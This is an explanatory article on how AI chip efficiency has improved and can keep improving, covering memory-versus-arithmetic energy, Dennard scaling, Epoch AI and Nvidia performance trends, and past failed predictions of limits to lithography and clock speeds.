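# AI hardware efficiency beyond transistor shrinking: can it keep improving without quantum computers?

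## What chip efficiency means and where the energy goes

AI hardware efficiency is the amount of useful computation a chip delivers per unit of time, energy or money. Nearly all AI today runs on digital silicon chips: graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them from Nvidia, and purpose-built processors such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). For about half a century, digital chips improved mainly because manufacturers kept making transistors smaller. Shrinking has slowed, and it now saves less energy than it once did. Engineers are therefore looking for gains in stacked chips and new materials, in circuits that do only AI arithmetic, in analog, optical and probabilistic hardware, and in quantum computers. How much any of these could add depends on where today's chips use energy, and a large part of it goes into moving numbers rather than calculating with them.

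### What an AI chip computes

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, determines whether current can flow between two others. Designers wire transistors in complementary pairs, so that one conducts when the gate voltage is high and the other conducts when it is low. This arrangement, called CMOS, is standard in digital chips. A few pairs make a logic gate, and enough logic gates make a circuit that multiplies two numbers.

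A neural network's computation consists mostly of such multiplications. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies its entries by stored numbers called weights or parameters, and adds up the products. With *n* inputs and *m* outputs, the weights form an *m* × *n* matrix, so the layer needs *m* × *n* multiplications and about as many additions. Engineers count each multiplication or addition as one floating-point operation (FLOP), so a layer needs about two FLOPs per weight.

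Training sets the model's weights. The model processes an example in a forward pass, software measures the error, and a backward pass calculates how each weight should change. The forward pass takes about two FLOPs per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) and the backward pass takes about four, so training takes roughly six. Inference runs the finished model and needs only the forward pass.

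Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, compare prefill to training because both are highly parallel and often limited by arithmetic speed. Decode is limited by memory, because each weight the chip fetches serves only one token before it must be fetched again, whereas in prefill it serves every token of the prompt. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that the language model Qwen3 moves roughly 100 times more data per FLOP in decode than in prefill. The gap depends on the workload. *SPAD* (2025) finds that decode becomes more limited by arithmetic speed when a server answers many users together, and that prefill becomes more limited by memory when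 prompts are very short.

Decode also uses most of the energy. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) measured about 1.72 joules for each additional token generated on a single A100, Nvidia's 2020 data-centre GPU, and found that prefill contributed a negligible amount.

### Operations per second, per joule and per dollar

Operations per second measure speed, operations per joule measure energy efficiency, and operations per dollar of hardware measure price-performance. A watt is a joule per second, so speed equals power multiplied by energy efficiency. A manufacturer can therefore sell a faster chip that is hardly more efficient by letting it draw more power. Froening (2026) starts from this equation to explain how chip performance now grows.

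Two Nvidia chips show the difference. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) lists a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit FLOPs per second for the H100 of 2022 and 2,500 trillion for the recent B300. The H100 draws up to 700 watts. The B300 draws 1,400, according to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (Nana Tchakoute and Tadonki, 2026). Speed rose 2.5-fold, but operations per joule rose only 26 percent, from 1.41 to 1.79 trillion. If the B300 also sold for 2.5 times the price of the H100, operations per dollar would be about the same.

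A chip's peak speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses for each number, and on whether the figure assumes sparsity, a mode that skips weights equal to zero. The H100 performs about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, and its 8-bit peak without sparsity is 1,979 trillion. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) gives the same figure as the chip's 16-bit peak, because Nvidia's specification there assumes sparsity. The same comparison includes the H200 NVL, which has a peak speed 16 percent lower than the H100's and a power limit 14 percent lower, so its operations per joule are almost the same. But it reads memory 43 percent faster, which may matter much more for decode.

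Real workloads rarely reach the peak, and the share they reach is called utilisation. Running time alone does not determine energy use. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports A100 runs whose durations matched within 10 percent but whose energy per GPU differed by a factor of up to 6.6.

### Switching energy and Dennard scaling

The energy cost of digital logic comes from charging wires. A wire, together with the transistor gates attached to it, acts as a capacitor with capacitance *C*. To turn a 0 into a 1, the power supply charges it to voltage *V*. That takes a charge of *CV*, and the supply delivers all of it at voltage *V*, so it gives up energy

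*CV* × *V* = *CV*².

The capacitor stores half of this, ½*CV*², and the transistor's resistance turns the other half into heat. When the 1 becomes a 0 again, the stored half turns into heat too. One full cycle therefore uses *CV*², and a circuit that repeats the cycle *f* times per second consumes *CV*²*f* of power. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) lists between 0.1 and 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) for switching one CMOS gate. That is at least tens of thousands of times the Landauer limit, the least heat that physics allows for erasing a bit.

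Because the voltage enters as a square, lowering it pays twice over. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM worked out what happens if a manufacturer shrinks a transistor and its voltage together, a rule now known as Dennard scaling. Borkar and Chien (2011), in *The Future of Microprocessors*, put numbers on one generation. All dimensions shrink to 0.7 of their former size, so each transistor takes half the area. Capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7, and the energy per switch falls to 0.7³, or about a third. The smaller transistors switch 1.4 times as fast. A chip of the same area then holds twice as many transistors, and its power changes by a factor of

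2 × 1.4 × 0.34 ≈ 1.

So every two years or so the customer got twice the transistors, running 40 percent faster, for the same electricity.

In practice the industry followed the recipe only loosely. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), show that supply voltage sat at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, and only then began to fall in step with transistor size. Power density rose 30-fold anyway, because designers raised clock speeds faster than the transistors alone would have allowed. And from the 130 nm process node onwards the voltage nearly stopped falling. (A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing; its nominal size no longer measures any one feature.)

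Leakage was the obstacle to lowering the supply voltage further. A transistor turns on at a certain threshold voltage, and a lower supply voltage requires a lower threshold if the circuit is to stay fast. But a transistor that is off still passes a little current, which grows exponentially as the threshold drops. The rate of that growth depends on temperature, which does not fall as transistors shrink. In an example from Horowitz and colleagues, changing the threshold by only about 0.16 volts changes leakage 100-fold. Designers of the time already accepted leakage of around 30 percent of active power as the best compromise.

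If the voltage in the sum above stays constant, energy per switch falls only to 0.7 with each generation, and the power of a same-sized chip becomes 2 × 1.4 × 0.7, or about double. No cooling system can keep up with that for long. Clock speeds stopped at 3 to 4 gigahertz in the early 2000s and have barely moved since, according to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026). Borkar and Chien give the example of a 45 nm desktop chip with an area of 100 square millimetres and a power budget of 65 watts. Filled entirely with logic, it would hold 75 million transistors and draw almost 90 watts. The budget covers only 50 million logic transistors, so the designers give the remaining area to memory, which runs cooler. Once power is the constraint, energy efficiency also determines speed, unless the owner is willing to supply and cool a chip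 that uses more power. Buyers of AI chips have been willing to do this, which is why the B300 is a 1,400-watt chip.

### Moore's law and Koomey's law

Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore for his 1965 projection, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It doesn't measure energy use. The corresponding trend in operations per joule is called Koomey's law, after the researcher Jonathan Koomey. Electronic Design's *Energy Efficiency of Computing* (2016) reports that operations per joule doubled about every 1.6 years from the first computers until 2000, and about every 2.6 years afterwards. In round numbers, the earlier pace multiplies efficiency by 100 in a decade and the later one by 16.

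Dennard scaling had linked the two laws, because the shrinking that doubled the transistor count also cut the energy per switch. After it failed, processors still went from over 100 million transistors in the mid-2000s to more than 10 billion in 2020, by Katti and colleagues' figures, while efficiency grew at the slower rate. We can therefore infer little about operations per joule from whether Moore's law still holds. Koomey's trend also describes general-purpose computers at full load, and AI chips have improved at a different rate.

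### Arithmetic against memory

Small, fast memory (SRAM) sits on the processor chip next to the arithmetic circuits. Larger, slower memory (DRAM) sits outside the chip. AI chips use a stacked kind of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mounted beside the processor in the same package. Moving data farther takes more energy because a longer wire has more capacitance, the *C* in the formula *CV*². At 45 nm, Borkar and Chien assume that moving one bit one millimetre takes about 0.1 picojoules (pJ, 10⁻¹² joules). At that rate, moving a 16-bit number ten millimetres across a chip takes about 16 pJ.

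Multiplying it takes far less energy. For the same 45 nm node, *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016) lists 0.62 pJ for a 16-bit integer multiplication and 20 pJ for a 64-bit floating-point one. The energy grows 32-fold for four times the bits because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. The energy needed to move a number grows only in proportion to its bits. At 8 bits, *Exstill* (2026) reports 0.246 pJ for a floating-point multiplication and the addition that follows it.

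The table compares the energy used by arithmetic and memory for 16-bit numbers. The 45 nm column comes from *Dark Memory*, and the A100 column is converted from component energies that Karfakis and colleagues use for that 7 nm chip.

| Energy for one 16-bit number | 45 nm circuits (2016 data) | A100, 7 nm (chip of 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply and add | 0.8 pJ | 1.4 pJ |
| Read from small on-chip memory | 8 pJ | 25 pJ |
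| Read from larger on-chip memory | 11 pJ | 75 pJ |
| Read from off-chip memory | 640 pJ | 210 pJ |

Comparisons across a row need care because the older figures describe bare circuits doing integer arithmetic, whereas the A100 figures come from tests on a complete GPU and include wiring and control. Within each column, an off-chip read uses between 150 and 800 times as much energy as the arithmetic on the number it delivers. For conventional DRAM, this ratio has grown over time. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) reports that the energy of a 32-bit floating-point operation fell from 3.7 pJ at 45 nm to 1.31 pJ at 7 nm, while a 64-bit read from conventional off-chip DRAM stayed at about 1,300 pJ. HBM reduced the read energy to between 250 and 450 pJ.

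Published figures for HBM's energy use differ several-fold, largely because they include different parts of the system. *RPU* (2026) cites 3.44 pJ per bit for HBM3e, a recent type, and *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (2026) models 6.2 to 6.7 pJ per bit for reads from its successor, HBM4. Karfakis and colleagues' total for the A100 is 13.1 pJ per bit, with 4.6 from the DRAM and 8.5 from overhead on the processor chip. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) divides the full 700 watts of an H100 board by its memory bandwidth and gets 26.1 pJ per bit. None of these figures is wrong, but a new memory that uses less energy per bit than the last figure may still use more than the first.

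In *Analyzing GPU Energy Consumption in Data Movement and Storage*, Delestrac, Miquel and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of a whole workload's energy goes to moving data. They ran small test programs on an A100 to find the lowest energy at which each level of memory could deliver data, then counted memory accesses while the chip trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. Data movement took 60 to 84 percent of the dynamic energy (the part that depends on what the chip is doing) under three software settings, and 29 percent under a fourth. Static energy, which the chip consumes whatever it runs, made up about 40 percent of the total. Even a large matrix multiplication with 1,365 FLOPs for every byte fetched, about as arithmetic-heavy as a workload gets, used around 30 percent of its total energy to move data.

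### A worked example: one matrix, one vector

Take a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, running in 16-bit precision on an H100, a chip of the 5 nm class. Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Watt-hours*, use 0.52 pJ per FLOP and 11.68 pJ per bit read from HBM. (They charge inference six FLOPs per weight, which is the training figure; the sum here uses two.)

- The matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 16.8 million weights, so the product takes 33.6 million FLOPs. At 0.52 pJ each, that is 17 microjoules.
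- The weights occupy 268 million bits. Reading them once at 11.68 pJ per bit takes 3,135 microjoules.
- Reading the input vector and writing the output adds about 1.5 microjoules.

Arithmetic accounts for 0.6 percent of the total energy. The chip's arithmetic units are also idle most of the time. Under the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, a chip's maximum speed is the lower of its peak and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the FLOPs it performs per byte. Here the chip performs one FLOP per byte and reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it can perform at most 3.35 trillion FLOPs per second, or 0.3 percent of its peak of 989 trillion.

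A chip can save energy by reusing the weights it reads. If 180 users need the same layer at the same moment, the chip can read the weights once and apply them to 180 vectors. Arithmetic and weight reading then use the same amount of energy, and the energy per vector drops from about 3,150 to 36 microjoules. Operators batch requests for this reason, and a chip's energy per token means little without the batch size. Batching is limited because users will wait only so long and each conversation has its own stored context, which the chip cannot share with other conversations.

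The sum makes the GPU look better than it is in one respect, because it counts only useful multiplications. Matrix circuits work on blocks of fixed size and fill the unused rows with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 decoding with small batches issued up to 64 times as many FLOPs as the model needed, and that this padding and the on-chip traffic it caused used up to 20.5 percent of dynamic energy.

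The result is similar for a complete model. *Exstill* puts the energy for the arithmetic alone at 0.89 millijoules per token for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model with 1.7 billion weights, with a long prompt and 8-bit numbers. Reading those weights once from HBM, at the 6.7 pJ per bit modelled above, would take about 90 millijoules, a hundred times as much. For a single user, a multiplier that consumed no energy would therefore save about one percent of the total, compared with nearly half in the 180-user example.

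## How fast AI chips have improved

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar rose about 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, a rate that doubles it every 1.7 years. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, still gives this estimate. Estimates of annual growth range from 36 to 62 percent for operations per second and from about 26 to 55 percent for operations per joule. These ranges are wide because researchers include different chips and years and treat changes in numerical precision differently.

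### Operations per dollar, 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI's estimate covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter it divides the combined performance of all chips sold by the money spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of chip *i* × units sold) / Σ (price of chip *i* × units sold)

Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number. A chip that runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 gets the same score at both, so quoting a lower precision normally doesn't raise the score. In constant 2025 dollars, one dollar bought 0.56 trillion bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. An exponential curve fitted to the 12 quarters rises 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Growth calculated from only the first and last quarters is 40 percent a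 year.

A smooth exponential fits these three years poorly because price-performance grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced the H100. Chips bought in 2025 averaged 91 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. By the last quarter of 2025, Blackwell chips made up about four-fifths of spending, and the average rose only 2 or 3 percent from the previous quarter. Some of the slow growth before mid-2024 had little to do with technology. About a tenth of 2024 spending went to the H20, which Nvidia designed mainly for export under US restrictions and which offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. The data contain essentially one change of chip generation, so future growth is more uncertain than the interval suggests.

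Epoch AI uses the peak figures in manufacturers' specifications, but its *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts utilisation in AI training at 20 to 70 percent. Software can also affect real performance. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, reported that six months of software tuning made the same H100 hardware 2.5 to 3 times faster on MLPerf, an industry benchmark.

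The prices aren't fully comparable either. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI uses what outside customers pay, which includes Nvidia's relatively high margin. Google and Amazon build chips mostly for their own data centres, so for these it uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar and Amazon's Trainium2 4.4 times, compared with 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. An outside buyer would probably pay more for the Google and Amazon chips. These two chips made up only about 5 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2025, so they raise that quarter's average by about 7 percent. But the difference in pricing matters for forecasts, because if competition cut Nvidia's margin, operations per dollar would jump without any change in the chips.

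### From the P100 to the GB300

A longer comparison starts with Nvidia's P100 of 2016. Epoch AI finds that the GB300 has about 200 times the P100's performance and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, which makes it about 37 times more cost-effective. Epoch AI dates the P100 to April 2016 and Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in the GB300, to August 2025, 9.4 years later. A 37-fold gain is log₂ 37 ≈ 5.2 doublings, so the doubling time is

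9.4 / 5.2 ≈ 1.8 years,

or about 47 percent a year. That is close to the rate for 2023 to 2025. Performance per GPU doubled every 1.2 years over the same period, while the price rose about 20 percent a year.

The factor of 200 partly reflects lower precision, even though the measure multiplies speed by the number of bits to cancel that effect. At 16 bits, Epoch AI lists 19 trillion operations per second for the P100 and 2,500 trillion for Blackwell Ultra, a ratio of only about 130. The multiplication cancels precision only if speed doubles whenever the bits halve, but on Blackwell Ultra speed more than triples from 8 bits to 4. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) lists 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits for the B300, a GPU of that generation. Its 4-bit mode therefore scores 1.56 times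 as high as its 8-bit mode, and 1.56 × 130 ≈ 200.

A dollar therefore buys about 24 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as it did with the P100, doubling about every two years. The same correction reduces the GB300's advantage over the H100 from 2.3 times to about 1.5 times.

### Operations per second and per joule

Epoch AI estimates that 16-bit speed has grown 36 percent a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* put the growth at 43 percent, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found 62 percent for 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025.

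Much of the gap between the lowest and highest figures comes from how Nvidia's Tensor Cores are counted. These circuits multiply whole small matrices, and Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have contained them alongside ordinary arithmetic units since 2017. Epoch AI treats the two kinds of circuit as separate series. Del Sozzo and colleagues join them, so the jump from one to the other counts as growth. They also use 32-bit speed for GPUs made before 2016, which had no 16-bit circuits, so the switch to 16-bit adds a second jump. Their figure describes what users of Nvidia's chips gained, while the 36 percent figure is a better guide to progress without another change of that kind.

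Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found that operations per joule on leading GPUs and TPUs had doubled every two years. Epoch AI published this in October 2024, before the power consumption of Blackwell chips was clear, but its page *AI energy use*, which has entries from September 2026, still gives roughly 40 percent a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Epoch AI's data but reports a slower rise of about 10-fold in a decade, or 26 percent a year. At 40 percent a year, the gain would have been 29-fold.

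Nvidia's newest chips also improved by less than 40 percent a year at fixed precision. The 26 percent improvement from the H100 to the B300 at 16 bits took about three years, which is 8 percent a year if the B300's power limit is 1,400 watts. Del Sozzo and colleagues infer a limit of 1,100 watts from the specifications of a multi-GPU system, which would make the rate about 18 percent a year. If each chip runs at its lowest precision, 8 bits for the H100 and 4 for the B300, operations per joule rose about 3.5-fold even at 1,400 watts. Most of the recent gain is therefore available only to models that work at 4 bits.

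| Trend | Source | Chips | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | Epoch AI | 24 chips, weighted by spending, 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Operations per dollar, 16-bit | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Operations per second, 16-bit | Epoch AI | Chips from many manufacturers | 36% | 2.3 years |
| Operations per second, 16-bit | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 62% | 1.4 years |
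| Operations per joule, 16-bit | Rahman | Leading GPUs and TPUs, to 2024 | 40% | 2 years |
| Operations per joule, 16-bit | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia's fastest GPU of each year, 2007–2025 | 55% | 1.6 years |
| Operations per joule | Stanford HAI | Leading chips over a decade | 26% | 3 years |
| Memory bandwidth | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 23% | 3.4 years |
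| Memory bandwidth per dollar | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 8% | 9 years |

The last two rows matter most for decode, where memory is the bottleneck. Bandwidth per dollar has grown about a fifth as fast as arithmetic per dollar, so the 49 percent trend is far too high for a model that answers one user at a time. Lower precision partly offsets the slower bandwidth growth, since reading a 4-bit weight takes a quarter of the memory traffic of a 16-bit one. Both per-dollar figures rest on incomplete data, because Del Sozzo and colleagues found no usable release price for roughly a third of the GPUs.

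### Where the gains came from

Nvidia describes its record with Huang's law, named after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. In the 2024 version, peak AI performance rose 1,000-fold in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the first figure is for 16-bit numbers and the second is for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, a mode that skips zero weights. Dividing by four for the fewer bits and by two for sparsity leaves a factor of about 130, as in the 16-bit comparison above.

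*DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) covers a longer period and splits the gain by cause. Dally puts the gain in single-chip inference performance at 5,000-fold, from Nvidia's K20X in 2012 to the B200. The factors he gives for the separate causes multiply to 4,800.

| Source of gain, 2012–2024 | Dally's factor | Scope for repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | Two more halvings reach 1 bit |
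| Matrix units and other complex instructions | 12.5 | Almost none |
| Smaller transistors, from 28 nm to 4 nm | 3 | Yes, but slowly |
| Sparsity | 2 | Some, if models tolerate more zeros |
| Two dies sold as one GPU | 2 | Yes, with more silicon and power |

**Smaller transistors.** Dally measured a threefold gain in performance per watt from smaller transistors, less than the sevenfold gain implied by the names of the process nodes. In his 2026 talk, he added that the spacing of the metal wires, which he considers the most important dimension, shrank by slightly less than a factor of three. Ideal Dennard scaling would have cut the energy per switch by as much in one generation, or about two years, as it fell over these 12 years.

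**Matrix units.** Before a GPU can calculate anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally estimates that this takes about 30 pJ in 45 nm circuits, while a 16-bit multiplication and addition takes 1.5 pJ. One matrix instruction performs 64 of these multiply-add pairs for 110 pJ and needs the 30 pJ overhead only once. The energy per pair falls about 14-fold, from 31.5 pJ to 2.2 pJ, which roughly matches his factor of 12.5.

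**Lower precision** is the largest factor and the one most open to dispute. Dally credits each halving of the bits with almost a fourfold gain, because the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. But Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's chips usually only double in speed when the bits halve. Three halvings would then explain a factor of 8, and the remaining factor of 4 would come from other improvements, such as more arithmetic units on each chip.

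**Higher power.** Dally doesn't list power as a separate factor, but his slides report a 5,000-fold gain in performance and a 1,250-fold gain in efficiency, so the power of a chip must have risen about fourfold. The second die can explain a doubling. The other doubling must be included in the remaining factors, which multiply to 2,400, almost twice the efficiency gain he reports. His split is therefore only a rough guide to the size of each cause.

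An earlier version of the list, in Dally's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), divided a 1,000-fold gain up to the H100 into factors of 16 for precision, 12.5 for complex instructions, 2.5 for smaller transistors and 2 for sparsity. The 2024 list adds factors of 2 from 4-bit numbers, 2 from the second die and only 1.2 from the manufacturing process. Of these three additions, only the manufacturing process reduces the energy used by an operation of the same precision, and its factor of 1.2 fits well with the 26 percent measured above between the H100 and the B300.

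### Which gains can be repeated

Matrix units gave a one-time gain in efficiency. Dally says instruction overhead in Nvidia's current GPUs is about 11 percent, so removing all of it would improve efficiency by at most about 12 percent.

There is still room to lower precision, though much less than in 2012. Going from 4 bits to 1 would make chips 4 times faster if speed doubles each time the number of bits halves, or cut the energy of multiplication by a factor of 16 if that energy falls with the square of the number of bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that the number of bits can keep falling. Dally is more hopeful and expects several more doublings, though he concedes that the easy steps are over. He points out that compression can store numbers in less than one bit each on average. Further gains from sparsity also depend on the model, because Nvidia's current version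 already requires two zeros in every group of four weights, and going further would require more zeros.

Manufacturers can make chips larger and supply them with more power as long as customers are willing to pay. Doing so does not increase operations per joule, and it increases operations per dollar only if the price grows more slowly than the speed.

Smaller transistors can continue to help, but a factor of three in 12 years is only about 10 percent a year. If nothing else improved, operations per joule would double every seven and a half years. In his 2024 slides, Dally forecast a further tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, without giving a date. Even this forecast, from a company that sells the chips, is less than a hundredth of the 1,250-fold gain he reports for the previous 12 years.

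## Past predictions that chip progress would stop

Engineers have predicted the end of chip progress since at least the 1970s. They were repeatedly wrong about how small a feature a factory could print. Their warnings about power and voltage mostly proved right, while Intel's published forecasts of 20-gigahertz processors from the same years were far too high. Machines and factories became as expensive as the pessimists feared, but the industry kept paying for them.

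### The smallest feature light can print

Chipmakers print circuits by lithography. A machine shines light through a patterned mask, and a lens projects the pattern onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating called resist. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, found that industry experts had confidently predicted the end of this method since 1977. They started from the Rayleigh criterion, the optical formula for the smallest feature a lens can project:

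smallest feature = *k*₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture grows with the size of the lens, and *k*₁ depends on the resist and on how well the factory controls its process. In 1977 the experts put *k*₁ at about 1 and the largest usable aperture at 0.167. The machines of the time used light with a wavelength of 436 nm, so they could print features of 2.6 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre). The experts doubted that anyone could go much below 240 nm, which gave a final limit of

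240 nm / 0.167 ≈ 1.44 µm.

The aperture of 0.167 came from the formula for depth of focus, the distance from the wafer's surface within which a projected image is sharp. Depth of focus equals 0.5 × wavelength / aperture². Factories wanted it to be three times the size of the smallest feature, which was wavelength / aperture. Setting 0.5 × wavelength / aperture² equal to 3 × wavelength / aperture gives an aperture of 0.5 / 3, or 0.167. The wavelength cancels out, so changing the light source would not change this aperture.

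The algebra was correct, but the numbers the experts put into it changed. Breakthroughs in lens design, several of them at Nikon and Canon, allowed apertures of up to 0.5. Manufacturers learned to work with a depth of focus no larger than the feature itself. Better resists and process control brought *k*₁ down to 0.8 in production and 0.5 in the laboratory. Henderson reports that by 1994 experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 µm and expected another technology to take over leading-edge production within three or four years.

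Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, also wrongly predicted several times that chips would stop shrinking. He once thought that 1 µm was about as far as the industry would go, but it passed that mark in 1986, according to *Moore's Law to rule for another decade*. Then he expected progress to stop at 0.25 µm. In a 1995 talk to lithographers, *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, he named 0.18 µm (180 nm) as the limit and said, "I do not see any way that conventional optics carries us any further." He admitted that some people had said this about 1 µm, but thought that this time the materials were the obstacle, because almost everything absorbs light of the shorter wavelengths. Eight years later, in *Keynote Transcript*, Moore (2003) reported production at 90 nm with light of 193 nm. Lithographers joke that the death of optical lithography is always seven years away, according to SPIE's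 *FAB Expectations*.

Companies spent heavily because of these predictions. According to Henderson, IBM alone put more than a billion dollars into X-ray lithography. SemiWiki attributes that programme's failure mostly to the assumption that optical lithography could not print features smaller than 0.25 µm.

Optical lithography eventually reached a limit. For a single exposure of evenly spaced lines, *k*₁ cannot fall below 0.25, because a finer pattern bends the light at angles too steep for the lens to catch. The best lenses for 193 nm light have an aperture of 1.35, so one exposure can print lines no narrower than 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nm. Factories printed finer patterns by splitting each one into several exposures, which added steps and cost. They now also use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. At the 7 nm node, one EUV exposure can replace three or four rounds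 of the older method, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine*. Moore told his 2003 audience that EUV was called soft X-rays until X-rays got a bad name in the industry. The experts of 1977 were right that chipmakers would eventually need something close to X-rays, but they were decades early and wrong about the feature size by a factor of about 40.

Lithographers are now having the same debate about EUV. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* describes proposals for what might follow it and notes that much of the supporting equipment doesn't exist yet. One proposal, from the Norwegian company Lace Lithography, is to draw patterns with helium atoms.

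### Transistor length and the "Red Brick Wall"

A transistor that a factory can print must also be able to switch off. If the channel, the stretch of silicon that the gate controls, is too short, current flows through it whatever the gate voltage. In 1995 the electrical engineer James Meindl calculated the minimum channel length, which the National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics* gives as about 100 nm for a conventional transistor with impurities spread evenly through the channel. His assumptions included a threshold voltage of 0.35 volts and a gate insulator 3 nm thick. A thinner insulator would give the gate more control, but electrons would start to tunnel through it.

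By August 2004, Intel (2004) had built working memory chips with gates 35 nm long. Gate insulators were already thinner than Meindl's 3 nm limit. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), a joint forecast to which 839 experts contributed, puts them at less than 2 nm and calls the resulting leakage impractical for many low-power devices. Manufacturers changed the design for which Meindl had calculated the limit, using a new insulating material that holds more charge at a given thickness, so that a thicker layer still gives the gate enough control. In 2003, Moore described an experimental version that cut leakage 100-fold, and Intel (2007) announced new insulator and gate materials for its 45 nm node.

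The same roadmap is the source of the "Red Brick Wall", which people often list among the failed predictions. The roadmap's tables mark a target in red when nobody knows a manufacturable way to reach it. The 1999 edition had so much red around 100 nm that it seemed progress might stop by 2005, and the 2001 edition moved the possible date to 2003. Yet the 2001 edition also scheduled a steady reduction to 22 nm in 2016 and, according to Semiconductor Digest, brought the date for 25 nm gates forward from about 2013 to 2007.

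These statements are compatible, because the red cells marked research problems. ITRS wrote that progress might end there without real breakthroughs, and the breakthroughs came. The roadmap's gate length for 2004 was 37 nm, very close to what Intel built that year. Scientific American's *Moore's Law* describes Intel using a 22 nm process in 2012, apparently four years ahead of the roadmap. But the roadmap's 22 nm is half the spacing of a memory chip's wires, while Intel's 22 nm is a node name, so the lead may be smaller or may not exist.

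### Clock speeds and supply voltage

Forecasts of clock speed, by contrast, were too optimistic. In June 2001, Intel (2001) announced transistors that would allow billion-transistor processors to run at nearly 20 gigahertz on less than one volt in about 2007. In December, the company was projecting 20 to 25 gigahertz for 2007, according to Route Fifty's *Intel lays the foundation for 20-GHz chips* (2001). ITRS predicted 6.7 gigahertz for 2007, 11.5 by 2010 and 28.8 by 2016. Clock speeds stopped rising at 3 to 4 gigahertz.

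The formula for switching power, *CV*²*f* for each circuit, shows what was wrong with the 20-gigahertz chip. AnandTech's *Facts from Intel* gives the figures for Intel's processor of the time, the Pentium 4: 42 million transistors at 1.5 gigahertz and 1.7 volts. The forecast chip would have had 24 times as many transistors, switching 13 times as fast, and the lower voltage would have cut the energy per switch to about 0.35 of its former value. Together these multiply power by

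24 × 13 × 0.35 ≈ 110.

Even if shrinking had cut the capacitance of each transistor and its wires to a quarter, the chip would have drawn about 27 times as much power as a Pentium 4. This estimate is somewhat high, because many of the billion transistors would have been memory, which switches less often. But the ITRS power limit for a high-performance chip rose only from 130 watts for 2001 to 190 for 2007.

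Intel's head of architecture, Pat Gelsinger, had warned in February 2001 that chips designed in the same way would match the heat of a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and that of the sun's surface five years later, as reported in The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001). In a conference paper that year, *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, he expected Moore's law to hold for another decade and power to limit what designers could do with the extra transistors. Both predictions came true. The industry adopted one of his remedies, which was to put several processor cores on a chip. Chips never reached the heat of the sun's surface, but his warning applied only if designers changed nothing.

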